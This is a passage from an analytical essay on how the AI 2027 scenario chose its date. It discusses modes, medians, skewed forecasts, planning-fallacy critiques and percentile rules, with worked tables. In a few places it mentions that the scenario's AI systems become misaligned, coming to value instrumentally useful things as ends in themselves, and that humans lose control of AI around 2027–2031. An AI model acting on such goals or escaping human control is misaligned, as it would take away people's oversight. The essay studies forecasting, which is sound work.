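| 4 | 1 year | 4 years | 5% |
| 8 | 0 years | 0 years | 0% |

In the last row, each step has a constant chance of finishing at any moment, so its most likely finishing time is right away, and a story built from those times ends as soon as it begins. Writers usually add detail to make a scenario more realistic, but the detail can make its date less realistic if they get the date by adding up each step's most likely length.

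The step-by-step method makes a story end too early when its writers ask how long each step will take, but the story may never end if they ask what will happen each month. In the eight-step version, the current step has about an 8% chance of finishing in any month, so the most likely outcome is always that it doesn't, and the story never gets past its first step. The AI 2027 author gave a similar example from the team's own work. If they had asked separately for each month which big algorithmic improvements would arrive, they might have included any specific one very late or never.

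### The most likely history is not a typical one

Even the single most likely history of the next few years, specified in full detail, would be a poor guide to what to expect. Another participant in the 2025 discussion explained why with an image in which each pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely image is completely black, but virtually all images generated this way are about 49% white.

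A randomly generated image of only 10,000 pixels will almost always have between 4,750 and 5,050 white ones. The all-black image is about 10⁸⁵ times as likely as any particular image with 4,900 white pixels, but there are so many speckled images that nobody generating images at random would ever see the black one. The participant added that the problem remains even if neighbouring pixels tend to match, as events in successive months might.

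Physicists have the same difficulty with a box of gas. They learn almost nothing useful from the most likely position and speed of every particle, so they work with overall quantities they can observe, such as pressure. The participant suggested that forecasters also choose an overall quantity that matters, such as the number of breakthroughs by some date, and take its mode. In the image example, the most likely number of white pixels is 4,900, which describes a typical image very well. The arrival year of a milestone is also an overall quantity, so a forecaster can talk sensibly about a modal year while thinking that the modal history, with every detail filled in, is useless.

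Choosing the likeliest next step can miss the likeliest history. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of leaving its AI companies alone and a 40% chance of merging them into one project. If it leaves them alone, three outcomes are possible, with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. If it merges them, one outcome has a 90% chance. A writer who always picks the likeliest next step leaves the companies alone and then chooses the 40% outcome, a history with a 24% chance overall. The merger followed by its likeliest outcome has a 36% chance. In the same discussion, someone compared this method to a language model that always picks its most likely next word and so may not produce the most likely sentence.

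For a story about AI, the most obvious sign of this problem is that too little goes wrong. Lifland gave the example on AXRP of a 3% chance each month that something "super crazy" happens. A writer who picks the likeliest outcome for each month will always leave it out. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%.

The most likely *number* of startling events over the 33 months is one, at 37.4%, just ahead of none, at 36.6%. But the one event could happen in any of the 33 months, so that 37.4% is split among 33 histories, each with a chance of about 1%. The uneventful history is therefore by far the most likely single history, even though it probably won't happen. If there are five independent kinds of startling event, each with a 3% monthly chance, the probability that none of them happens falls to less than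 1%, but the uneventful history is still more likely than any other.

How a writer groups the possibilities also affects other parts of the story, including the AI systems' goals. According to the AI 2027 author, if the team had listed possible AI goals in very fine detail, good alignment with human wishes would have been more likely than any one misaligned goal. Choosing the most likely item on that list would have produced a happy story. But the team thought misalignment of some kind was more likely overall in this scenario, so they chose misalignment first and then picked one of the more likely misaligned goals.

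The team chose to have the AI systems come to value, as goals in themselves, things that are useful for almost any purpose. Lifland told AXRP that, as he recalled, the team had given this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, and he thought any equally specific guess would also have been unlikely. Grouping the possible goals differently could have changed the scenario's ending even if the team's underlying probabilities had stayed the same.

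### Plans without delays

Some readers saw AI 2027's early date as a case of the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by imagining it going to plan. Max Harms, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in MIRI's essay *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his own views. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in the scenario expected events to go as fast as it depicts. He thought that repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step had made the story unrealistically smooth.

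Harms listed events that could interrupt a smooth story, including tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, a crucial chief executive who turns out to be a criminal, and drastic new regulations. A surprise such as a hardware breakthrough could also speed things up, but he argued that surprises can't speed things up as much as they can slow them down. Adding a few such events would capture some of the strangeness of the real future, but it would also make the story less realistic because those particular events probably won't happen. So in Harms's account, humans lose control at the end of 2027 in the modal narrative, and probably around 2030 or 2031 in the median one.

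Harms's account of the surprises is persuasive, but they don't fully explain the gap between his two dates. He pointed out that forecasts of AGI's arrival on two prediction platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, both had modes at about the end of 2027 and medians in 2031. Forecasters can take wars and regulations into account, and their forecast may still have that gap simply because it is right-skewed. The step-by-step error is a separate problem that would make a story end before the forecast's peak. In the four-step example, the naive story ends at four years, the forecast peaks at seven and the median is 7.67. Harms's modal narrative ends close to where the platforms' forecasts peaked, so the three years or so between it and his median narrative mostly reflect ordinary skew.

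A commenter under Ord's essay on broad timelines made a related comparison with everyday planning. The commenter might estimate that a project will take six months, but writing out the steps would give only four, because the estimate includes two months for expected and unexpected delays. The six-month estimate is more useful to someone who has to fit the project into a larger plan. A colleague who wants to follow the reasoning or improve the plan may learn more from the four-month version, because they can criticise each step. On this view, AI 2027 was the plan with its steps written out, and medians of 2028 and 2031 allowed for different kinds of delay.

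The critic who had wanted a later scenario year was not convinced. He thought "things go roughly as expected" meant a date between 2028 and 2031, and that 2027 was what would happen if every improvement in AI arrived without a roadblock. Part of this disagreement is about the word "expected". A manager can expect a project to be delayed without expecting any particular delay. The manager may honestly expect each step of the four-month plan to go as written, and still expect the whole project to take two months longer. A reader who sees only the plan can't tell that the manager would add those two months.

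The comparison is a good argument for writing out a plan in detail, but a weaker argument for using the plan's total as a date. The colleague could criticise a six-month plan just as easily if it included the buffers. The comparison also doesn't describe how the AI 2027 team got its date, since they didn't remove buffers from a later estimate.

### How much of this applies to AI 2027

The error of adding up each step's likeliest length probably did not set AI 2027's date. The year was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the writing began, and a median for the whole process already allows for delays. If the team had added up likely lengths, the story should have ended noticeably earlier than their modal years, but it ended at or within about a year of them. The Timelines Forecast also found 2027 to be one of the most likely years for the superhuman coder in all of its model-based forecasts. The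 story was early compared with the forecasters' all-things-considered medians, which ranged from 2028 to 2033, but no earlier than one would expect of a modal year in a skewed forecast.

The error could still have come from Kokotajlo's original median, which he based largely on his sense of how much work was left. Such an estimate can easily leave out delays that nobody has thought of yet. There is no direct evidence that his did, and one year's movement in his median before publication is weak evidence either way.

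The team did choose many of the events within the story step by step, but they avoided the most extreme form of the problem. They assumed that some algorithmic improvements would probably arrive before the superhuman coder, then chose the ones that seemed most likely, even though some of these had less than a 50% chance of arriving so soon. The scenario therefore includes AI systems that reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, and a memory bank that many copies of an AI share, both of which arrive shortly before the superhuman coder.

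A fairly smooth story also suits an early date, because histories in which the milestone arrives early tend to have few delays. In the four-step example, if the total is four years, the steps average one year each. A story with four steps of about a year each is therefore a reasonable picture of how the milestone could arrive in four years, although four years is a bad estimate of when it will arrive. The story would still be too tidy, since even in four-year histories the length of a single step typically differs from one year by about seven months.

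This gives AI 2027 a better defence than the claim that every step was likely. It can serve as an account of what an arrival in 2027 would involve, while a forecast of the date gives the probability of 2027. Harms's complaint that the story is too smooth is then weaker as an objection to the lack of long delays, since they would not fit such a story. The complaint still applies to the lack of other surprises, such as a terrorist attack or a scandal, which could shake up politics without delaying AI research very much.

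### Correcting the method

The simplest correction is to forecast the date of the main event as a whole, end the story there, and then decide how long each step takes. In the four-step example, a story that ends in the modal year covers seven years, so its steps must average 21 months. If it ends at the median, they must average 23 months. Both averages are well above the one year that seems most likely for each step on its own. The extra months could go to one long delay or several short ones, and the story will probably be more believable if they are spread unevenly.

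Fixing the end date doesn't add surprises to the story, so the writer also has to sample some. One way is to list several kinds of disruptive event, estimate a monthly chance for each, and use a random number generator to determine which ones happen and when. With Lifland's 3% a month over 33 months, this would give no startling event 37% of the time, one event 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. To leave less to luck, the writer could first decide how many surprises a typical history contains, then choose plausible ones. The AI 2027 team did something like this for algorithmic improvements, but much less for political and economic shocks.

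The two corrections affect each other. If a sampled event would delay AI development by eight months and the end date is fixed, the writer has to make up the eight months elsewhere, perhaps by including a lucky breakthrough or shortening a later step. If the rest of the story then moves implausibly fast, the scenario year may be too early for a story with that event.

Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to keep AI 2027 from being too normal but probably didn't go far enough, and that maybe they should have sampled more crazy events. He also saw that each crazy event gives critics something to attack, and that they will usually be right that this exact event is very unlikely.

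## Whether the most likely year is a defensible choice

A team of writers that has avoided the errors of step-by-step forecasting and knows its own probability distribution well still has to put the main event in some year. People who argued about AI 2027's date rarely wrote their arguments out in full. Stating the premises shows that the two sides disagree less about probabilities than about what a scenario year is for.

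### The argument for the mode

The simplest argument for the modal year has three premises:

1. A story needs one year for its main event.
2. The best year to choose is the one most likely to be right.
3. The year most likely to be right is the mode.

The third premise is true by definition, as long as everyone divides time into calendar years. The first has exceptions. Writers can stop their story before the main event, as Kokotajlo did in 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI. But a story that stops early leaves out the event readers most need to think about, and Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* partly to finish the one he had started. Writers could also count months from the main event instead of using calendar dates, but then they couldn't say how much computing power exists or who is president.

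The second premise is the main problem. In the earlier lognormal example, the modal year, 2028, is only half a percentage point more likely than 2027, which is a poor reason to prefer it. It is about one and a half times as likely to be right as the median year, 2031, but still has a nearly 90% chance of being wrong. The premise also implies that every wrong year is equally bad, and hardly any reader would agree.

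The phrase "most likely" can also mislead. According to Lifland on AXRP, the team applied it to misalignment and government involvement as well as to the date. The most likely answer to a yes-or-no question such as misalignment has a better than even chance of being right, while the most likely of dozens of possible dates may have a chance of one in nine. A reader who sees the same phrase used for both could easily put as much confidence in the date as in the yes-or-no answer.

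One of the scenario's authors gave a better defence in 2025, saying it wasn't clear whether to choose the mode or the median, provided the authors saw a substantial chance of arrival by the modal year. All of them gave the superhuman coder at least about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Kokotajlo gave it nearly 50%.

This defence depends only on the cumulative chance of arrival, so it would support 2028 or 2029 at least as well as 2027. It justifies 2027 as an acceptable year, but not as the best one.

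### The argument for the median

Someone who prefers the median can keep the first premise and replace the second with the claim that the best date is one the authors think is equally likely to prove too early or too late.

| Scenario year | Chance of arrival before it | Chance of arrival in it | Chance of arrival after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (contains the mode) | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| 2031 (contains the median) | 50% | 8% | 42% |

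Choosing the median year lowers the chance of being exactly right by about four percentage points, but it also lowers the chance that the event comes after the scenario year by 27 points. That trade-off seems worthwhile for anyone who expects readers to complain when the event is late.

The usual reply is that the median year is less likely than the modal one and may have nothing else to distinguish it. Ord observed that the median of Kokotajlo's forecast falls at an unremarkable point on the slope of the distribution. One critic of AI 2027 couldn't think of any reason to tell such a precise story without believing it. Setting the story in the median year, 2031, wouldn't meet that objection, because this forecaster gives a 92% chance that the event won't happen that year.

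A story also contains several milestones, and the gap between their median dates can differ from the median time between them. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were three years apart, but that his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because he was adding one long-tailed wait to another. If a writer put each milestone at Lifland's median date, the takeoff in the story would last more than twice as long as his median for it. A writer who uses medians therefore still has to choose which milestone to put at its median, then date the others from there.

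Choosing the median over the mode makes a difference of only one year in Kokotajlo's own forecast, where the mode for the superhuman coder was 2027 and the median was early 2028. One of his co-authors considered the two years about equally justified. The argument for the median is much stronger when applied to Lifland's forecast, whose median for AGI was 2031.

### A later year, to stay credible

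Neither argument covers what happens after publication, which was many critics' main concern. The commenter who wanted the scenario set in 2029 or 2030 thought a later date would keep it relevant for longer. Another critic pointed out that, by the authors' own beliefs, "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed". A third feared that in 2028 people would take AI alignment about as seriously as they took the 2012 apocalypse in 2013.

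The authors' forecasts support this worry, since each of them put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 below 50%. A co-author called the concern very reasonable, said that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer, set the story later, or both, and hoped to set future scenarios further out. The project has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

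One participant in a later discussion doubted that the year in the title would matter much. If AI progress by the end of 2027 is so fast that nobody expects AI to remain a normal technology, nobody will criticize the authors for the title, and if progress is slower than that, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

This is right about the extreme cases. If progress stalls for a decade, a 2029 scenario fails only two years later than a 2027 one, so the authors gain very little from the later date. The case in between is harder. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, and in early 2028 AI is impressive but people still run the companies. Specialists would probably see the scenario as slightly early. A legislator who remembers only the title might see it as a failed prophecy, with two years still left to prepare. A later year helps most in this kind of future, which was fairly likely given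 the authors' medians of 2028 and 2031.

The damage can also begin before the date passes. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented the team's new forecasts as a postponement, although it mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then December 2030. If the story had been set in 2030, that forecast would have matched it, leaving no delay to report. This is evidence for choosing a later year, but the match would have been partly luck, since the medians had moved later that winter and moved earlier again in the spring.

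Setting the scenario in 2030 to protect Kokotajlo's reputation would have understated his alarm, because in April 2025 both his mode and his median were earlier than that. For Lifland, 2030 lay between the mode and the median and would have been an ordinary compromise.

The other drawback of a later year is length. If a story starts in mid-2025 and reaches its main event in 2030, its writers have to invent about three more years of politics and technology, including an American presidential election. Readers would then have more dated predictions to check and be more likely to find one that had already proved wrong.

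### An early year, as a warning

The case for an early year starts from the fact that people often prepare for things they don't expect. If preparing for AGI by the end of 2027 costs one unit and would prevent ten units of harm if AGI came that soon, then preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. All of the authors gave a higher probability than that, so by this calculation preparing was worthwhile whether their medians were 2028 or 2031.

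Early arrivals may also deserve more attention than their probability suggests. Lifland told AXRP that slow takeoffs feel less pressing to him because people can do something about them later, and the same reasoning applies to late arrivals. A commenter elsewhere argued that if governments can be expected to weigh risks sensibly in the future, an early arrival is the case in which their decisions need to be changed now. Harms recalled Kokotajlo saying on a podcast that he was much less pessimistic about superintelligence developed after 2030 than before.

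Suppose a warning about a given year helps only if the event comes in that year, and the value of a warning given today falls by a fixed percentage for each year later the event comes. The best year to write about is then the one for which the probability times the value of a warning is highest. In the lognormal example, that year is 2027 if the value falls by between about 5% and about a third a year. If it falls faster, 2026 is better than 2027. On these assumptions, the wish to warn people justifies a year slightly earlier than the mode, but not one far out in the early tail.

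The assumptions favor early dates, because a story set in 2030 could also persuade people to prepare for 2027, though it would be less urgent.

A more serious objection, raised by one commenter, is that most people treat a 10% chance of disaster either as something that won't happen, because 10% is small, or as something that will, because the outcome is so bad. A vivid story would move them from the first attitude to the second. They would then expect the specific events of the scenario, and might dismiss later, better-supported warnings when 2027 turned out to be uneventful. If that's right, much of an early warning's effect comes from people misunderstanding how likely the disaster is.

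Some people thought that anyone who really believes AGI is close should say so loudly, so that others can respond with suitable urgency and publicly correct the forecaster if it doesn't happen. This is a good argument for stating the forecast, but it supports setting the story in an early year only if the authors are willing to be judged by that year.

Warning people was not the main reason for AI 2027's date. When a commenter asked whether the authors had chosen a short timeline to frighten people, Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. A co-author recalled giving some weight to showing that things could get crazy very soon, but wasn't sure whether this had affected the decision.

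### What evidence would settle it

The two arguments from consequences rest on opposite predictions about readers, so researchers could use evidence to decide between them. They could give randomly chosen people the same story set in 2027, set in 2030, or with no year in the title, then compare how many people finish each version, what probabilities those people give for various dates, and what policies they support.

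The most important measurement would come in 2028, if AGI hadn't arrived by then. If readers of the 2027 version still took the risk about as seriously as readers of the 2030 version, the credibility argument would be much weaker. If they had stopped paying attention, the 2027 version would need to have had a large effect in its first two and a half years to make up for losing them.

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI 2027, and the reception of the real scenario is no substitute for one. The authors reported almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks. Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations. He thought many readers had rightly concluded that AGI could come quickly, and that the name had contributed to the focus on timelines. But he also thought Alexander's rewriting had probably contributed a great deal to the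 scenario's success. A well-written "AI 2030" might have done nearly as well, or journalists might have ignored it because the date seemed too distant.

The evidence so far is also one-sided, because an early date attracts attention at once and most of its drawbacks appear after the date has passed. Anyone judging the choice in 2026 can see that a million people visited, but can't yet see how they will react in January 2028.

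### The conditional reading

All of these arguments assume that the scenario year is a prediction of when the event will happen. A scenario could instead be conditional, describing roughly what would happen if AGI arrived in 2027. The year would then have to be plausible, but it wouldn't have to be the mode or the median. Similarly, an engineer can study what a flood of a certain height would do to a town without thinking that height is the most likely one.

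Alexander encouraged something like this reading on the day of publication, in an Astral Codex Ten post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested that readers think of the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", meaning that the authors put about 80% of their probability on slower developments and about 20% on developments at least this fast. Another co-author later used the same figure to describe how aggressive AI 2027 had been relative to that co-author's own forecast.

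The same year can be both the mode of a forecast and an 80th percentile fast scenario. In the lognormal example, the chance of arrival by the mode is 21%. The "80th percentile" label doesn't fit Kokotajlo's forecast, though, because he put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at nearly 50%. The story's timing was close to his central forecast but fast compared with most of his colleagues' forecasts.

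The wording of *AI 2027* is harder to read conditionally. Its summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission, predicts that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact over the next decade and calls the scenario "our best guess about what that might look like". The introduction also includes the sentence "Our goal is predictive accuracy". The first quotation alone could be a guess about the events and not their date, but under a purely conditional reading, an arrival in 2031 wouldn't count against the scenario's accuracy. Together with the year in the title, these statements give readers reason to count the date as part of the prediction.

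Defending AI 2027 conditionally therefore means giving up something the text claimed, but it may still be the best way to use the scenario now. Someone who thinks 2027 is much too early can ask whether, if AI began to automate its own development, companies would race each other, China would steal an AI system and misalignment would go unnoticed.

Writers who mean their story conditionally must adjust its other details to fit the condition, because the condition changes what else is likely. Lifland told AXRP that he considers the speed of takeoff strongly correlated with the time left until AI automates coding. If full coding automation comes within a year, it must have taken less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, and the next steps will probably take less as well. A conditional story set in an early year should therefore have a faster takeoff than its writers expect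 on average, and one set in 2040 should have a slower one. For the same reason, changing the dates isn't enough to turn a 2027 story into a 2040 story, though a shift of a year or so would probably do little harm.

The conditional reading also doesn't explain why the writers chose this year. A story about AGI arriving in 2060 could be an equally good conditional forecast, so preferring an earlier year requires another reason, such as its probability or the value of a warning. Lifland and his colleagues could give both kinds of reason for 2027. Under the conditional reading, they still have to defend their choice, but they don't have to show that 2027 is the best year.

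### One author's forecast or a pool

Authors can use their mode or median only if they agree on a distribution, and the AI 2027 team didn't. Their forecasts are also easy to confuse with other people's. The critic who found the name odd listed 2028, 2030 and 2033 as the authors' medians for the superhuman coder, but only the 2030 figure came from one of the scenario's authors, Lifland. The others came from outside forecasters who contributed to the timelines research.

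One option is to pool the forecasts by averaging the probabilities each author gives to each year. The next table shows this for two imaginary authors, A and B, whose medians are 2028 and 2031. These match Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, but B's most likely year is much later than Lifland's was, to make the effect easier to see.

| Year | Author A | Author B | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|---|
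| 2026 | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 2027 | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| 2028 | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| 2029 | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| 2030 | 7% | 15% | 11% |
| 2031 | 5% | 18% | 11.5% |
| Later, or never | 18% | 40% | 29% |

The pool's mode is 2027, the same as A's. B gives 2027 only a 5% chance, but A gives it so much probability that it is still the most likely year after averaging. The pool's median moves to 2030, between A's and B's. Its cumulative probability is 48.5% at the end of 2029 and 59.5% at the end of 2030.

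As B's share of the weight rises from zero to 100%, the pool's median moves from 2028 through 2029 and 2030 to 2031. The mode stays at 2027 until B has about two-thirds of the weight, then jumps to 2031. A narrow distribution has a taller peak than a wide one, so a team that pools its forecasts and takes the mode may be publishing the view of its most confident member.

For AI 2027, pooling would probably have left the mode at about 2027, because all of the authors had modes near that year, but the pooled median would have been later than Kokotajlo's. The co-author conceded that it would have been reasonable to push for a date between their views, which was in effect a proposal for something like the pooled median. The midpoint between 2028 and 2031 is the middle of 2029, close to the 2029 or 2030 that the critic had asked for. The co-author's reason for such a date was to represent the whole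 team, and the critic's was to protect the team's reputation.

There is still a good case for using one person's forecast. A scenario combines beliefs about timing, takeoff, politics and the goals of AI systems, and these beliefs affect each other. One person's beliefs are more likely to fit together than a set of averages. In the table, 2030 isn't the most likely year for either author, and a story set then might combine A's reasons for expecting rapid progress with B's reasons for expecting delays in a way neither finds convincing. This is part of the co-author's objection to design by committee.

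But the summary said "our best guess", and readers are likely to take "our" to mean everyone named on the page. If the date is the lead author's view, the text should attribute it to them. The others can then honestly sign the scenario if they consider the year plausible, as Kokotajlo's co-authors say they did. Their endorsement is weaker than a shared best guess, so the date has less support than five names suggest.

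### The cost of rewriting

The last reason for keeping 2027 was that moving the story would have taken work. Alexander candidly remarked that the change would be annoying, and critics could easily take this as an admission that the date was arbitrary.

The work needed to correct a small discrepancy is a respectable reason for leaving it alone. A difference of one year was minor compared with the width of everyone's distribution, and a delay would have shortened the warning for anyone who needed it. But the work involved doesn't make the original date more accurate, and it becomes a weaker reason as the gap grows. Three extra months of work might not be worth it to move a story by one year, but could easily be worth it to move a story by four, when readers may base real decisions on the date.

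A title without a year would have taken some emphasis off the date without any change to the story. Kokotajlo has said that the team surveyed its members about the name, and that his own top choices were, in order, "What 2027 Looks Like", "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight he thinks only the third would have been better than "AI 2027". Even that option came with a web address that included the year. One reader objected that the third name would have been inaccurate in a different way, because only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence looks like.

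The co-author who discussed these criticisms in most detail now thinks the team probably should have done more, perhaps including a rewrite once Kokotajlo's median had changed. Kokotajlo's condition for a rewrite was that 2027 had become implausible, not just slightly less likely than 2028. So in practice the team required the year to be plausible, and preferred but did not require it to be the mode.

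## Whether any year between the 15th and 85th percentiles will do

"Plausible" is a vague word, and the 15-to-85 rule at least attaches numbers to it. Under the rule, authors may choose the mode if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and they are transparent about the choice.

Under this rule the scenario year still has to be the mode. Someone who remembers only the range could mistake the rule for the much looser claim that any year in the range will do, which the co-author who proposed the rule didn't make. In the earlier lognormal example, with a median of January 2031 and a spread of 0.8, the rule allows only 2028, while the looser claim allows about a dozen years.

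The co-author was answering a complaint about honesty, so the rule is best read as a test of whether a modal year is an honest choice, which is a lower standard than the best choice. The co-author stated it in one sentence of a comment and did not derive it. The 15th and 85th percentiles may come from habit, since the 16th and 84th percentiles of a bell curve are one standard deviation from the middle.

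In a right-skewed forecast, the mode usually comes before the median, and so well before the 85th percentile, which means only the lower limit is likely to rule it out. The upper limit matters only for the looser claim that any year between the two limits will do.

A calendar year also covers several percentiles. In the lognormal example, 2027 starts at about the 8th percentile and ends at the 19th, so whether it passes depends on which date in the year is used. Unless otherwise stated, the calculations below use the end of the year, which makes it easier for an early year to pass.

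### A possible basis for the range

One way to justify a range like this is to ask when someone should plan to be ready for AGI. Suppose that each year of being caught unprepared costs them *a*, and each year of being ready too early costs them *b*. Let F be the chance that AGI arrives by the date they choose. Moving the date one day later costs an extra day of *a* if AGI has already arrived, which has probability F, and saves a day of *b* if it hasn't, which has probability 1 − F. They should keep moving the date later until the two balance:

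a·F = b·(1 − F), so F = b/(a + b).

The best planning date is therefore the percentile b/(a + b), which is the median if the costs are equal. The 15th percentile is best if a year of being unprepared costs 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as much as a year of being ready too early, and the 85th is best if that ratio is reversed. The table gives the resulting dates for the forecaster in the lognormal example.

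| Cost of a year unprepared : cost of a year too early | Best percentile | Planning date |
|---|---|---|
| 19 : 1 | 5th | August 2026 |
| 5.7 : 1 | 15th | August 2027 |
| 3 : 1 | 25th | mid-2028 |
| 1 : 1 | 50th | January 2031 |
| 1 : 5.7 | 85th | September 2038 |

So the range contains the best planning date for anyone who thinks that one error, planning for too early or too late a date, is at most 5.7 times as bad as the other. That is a reasonable motivation for a range, but it fits the looser claim better than the co-author's rule, because the calculation doesn't use the mode. The figure of 5.7 is also arbitrary. Someone who thinks that being unprepared for AGI could be fatal might well choose a ratio of 19 to 1 or higher, which would put their planning date before the start of the range.

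Preparing too early can also do harm. Lifland, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elifland, wrote that people mostly shouldn't do things that will backfire badly if AGI takes a long time. A student who abandons a degree because AGI might arrive in 2027 has a much larger *b* than an official who spends an afternoon on an emergency plan.

A well-chosen planning date may not be the right date for a story, because a story has only one date and some of its readers, such as a student and an official, should plan for different years.

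Some plans don't need a planning date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the start of planning to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value he would otherwise expect from it. He used to think there wasn't enough time for another book, but now finds that argument weaker. His calculation uses the total probability that the book will be too late, so he doesn't have to name the year in which AI will arrive.

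### When a mode fails the test

For a lognormal forecast, the chance of arrival by the mode depends only on the spread σ, and it drops below 15% once σ exceeds 1.04. At that spread, the wait at the 90th percentile is about 14 times the wait at the 10th, so a forecaster whose 80% interval runs from one year away to 14 years away has a mode at about the 15th percentile.

The word "roughly" in the rule makes a big difference here. The next table shows what happens if the lower limit moves.

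| Lower limit | Matching cost ratio | Largest σ at which the mode passes | 90th-percentile wait divided by 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 9 : 1 | 1.28 | 27 |
| 15th percentile | 5.7 : 1 | 1.04 | 14 |
| 20th percentile | 4 : 1 | 0.84 | 8.6 |
| 25th percentile | 3 : 1 | 0.67 | 5.6 |

The 10th and 20th percentiles could both count as "roughly" the 15th, but a lower limit at the 10th allows a ratio three times as large as one at the 20th. The mode in the lognormal example is at the 21st percentile, so it would be within the range if the lower limit were the 20th percentile but outside it if the limit were the 25th.

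It makes some sense for very uncertain forecasters to fail the rule, because uncertainty alone moves their mode earlier. With a median wait of six years and σ of 1.2, the mode is June 2026, at the 12th percentile, and the 15th percentile is in September 2026. A story set in June could fail the rule. Moving it three or four months later would satisfy the looser claim but would hardly make it a better guide to the future.

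The rule rejects some uninformative modes but accepts others. In the earlier example with a constant 10% chance each year, the mode ends at the 10th percentile, so the rule rejects it, rightly, since it is uninformative about timing. With a constant 16% chance, the mode is just as uninformative but passes. Even at 10%, the mode passes if a writer divides time into two-year periods, because the first period then ends at the 19th percentile.

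Ord's own forecast is a harder case. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away, a ratio of 33. A lognormal with that interval would have a σ of about 1.37 and a mode at the 9th percentile, well below the 15th. But its median would be about 2043, and Ord's is 2038, so the curve doesn't fit his beliefs very well.

His other numbers give a better estimate. He puts about 10% on the first three years (an average of 3.3% a year), another 10% on the next two (5% a year), and 30% on the seven or so years between then and his median (4.3% a year). The peak is therefore probably about three to five years away, between the 10th and 20th percentiles, and could be on either side of the 15th.

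The lognormal shortcut gives the wrong result for Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for TED-AI. A lognormal with his 80% interval would have its mode at roughly the 10th percentile, outside the acceptable range, but his actual mode was at the 27th, comfortably within it. A wide interval is a reason to check where the mode lies, but the check has to use the forecaster's own probabilities.

### How much the range allows

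The looser claim has the opposite problem, because a wider forecast makes it easier for a year to fall inside the range. This table shows the effect for three lognormal forecasts, all made in January 2025 with a median of January 2031.

| Spread σ | 15th percentile | 85th percentile | Width of the range | Does the mode pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | December 2028 | January 2034 | 5 years | Yes |
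| 0.8 | August 2027 | September 2038 | 11 years | Yes |
| 1.2 | September 2026 | October 2045 | 19 years | No |

The looser claim gives the forecaster who knows least the widest range of years to choose from. This forecaster is also the only one of the three whose mode fails the co-author's rule, so the difference between the claim and the rule matters most in this case.

Ord's range is even wider. His 15th percentile is probably around 2030. If his distribution is roughly lognormal between the median and the 90th percentile, his 85th percentile is in the early 2090s. A writer who shared his beliefs could set the main event in any of about sixty years.

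Two stories from the same range can support conflicting policies. For the forecaster with a spread of 0.8, both 2028 and 2035 fall inside the range. Ord expects a world that gets transformative AI in 2028 to look much like today's, probably with the same American president and the same leading companies. By 2035, he thinks, a burst bubble could have removed some of those companies, China could be ahead in chips because export controls pushed it to build its own industry, and unemployment could have made AI a major political issue. A story set in 2028 might persuade a government to regulate the existing companies urgently, while one set in 2035 might persuade it to avoid rules that fit today's companies too closely.

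This isn't a defect if the range only tests honesty, since two writers can honestly illustrate different parts of one forecast. But then knowing that a story passes the test helps a reader very little in deciding whether to prepare for that story or a completely different one.

### AI 2027, forecaster by forecaster

Applying the rule to AI 2027 requires knowing the probability each forecaster gave, in April 2025, that a milestone would arrive by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo gave the superhuman coder a nearly 50% chance, which is well within the range of 15% to 85%.

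His median and mode for AGI also put 2027 between the 15th and 85th percentiles. Because his median was 2028, he gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. His most likely year was 2027, so 2028 was no more likely than 2027, and at least half of that 50% must come before 2028. His chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was therefore at least 25%, and it was below 50% because his median was later.

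The others require some estimation. AI 2027's Timelines Forecast gives three forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder: Lifland's, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval of 2026 to after 2050; Jurkovic's, with a median of 2028 and an interval of 2026 to 2040; and one from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch, with a median of 2033 and an interval of 2027 to after 2050. The estimates below come from fitting a lognormal distribution to each median and 10th percentile. They are ranges because the 10th percentiles were published as years, without months. The estimates for Lifland's AGI forecast are based on the assumption that his whole distribution was a year later than the one for the superhuman coder, as his median was.

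| Forecaster | Milestone | Chance by the end of 2027 | At or above the 15th percentile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman coder | nearly 50% | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 25% to 50% | Yes |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 23% to 34% | Yes |
| Lifland | AGI | 10% to 23% | Unclear |
| Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 36% to 44% | Yes |
| FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 10% to 18% | Unclear |

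Jurkovic and the FutureSearch forecasters did not write the scenario. The three authors missing from the table, Larsen, Dean and Alexander, all gave at least about a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, so 2027 falls between their 15th and 85th percentiles for that milestone.

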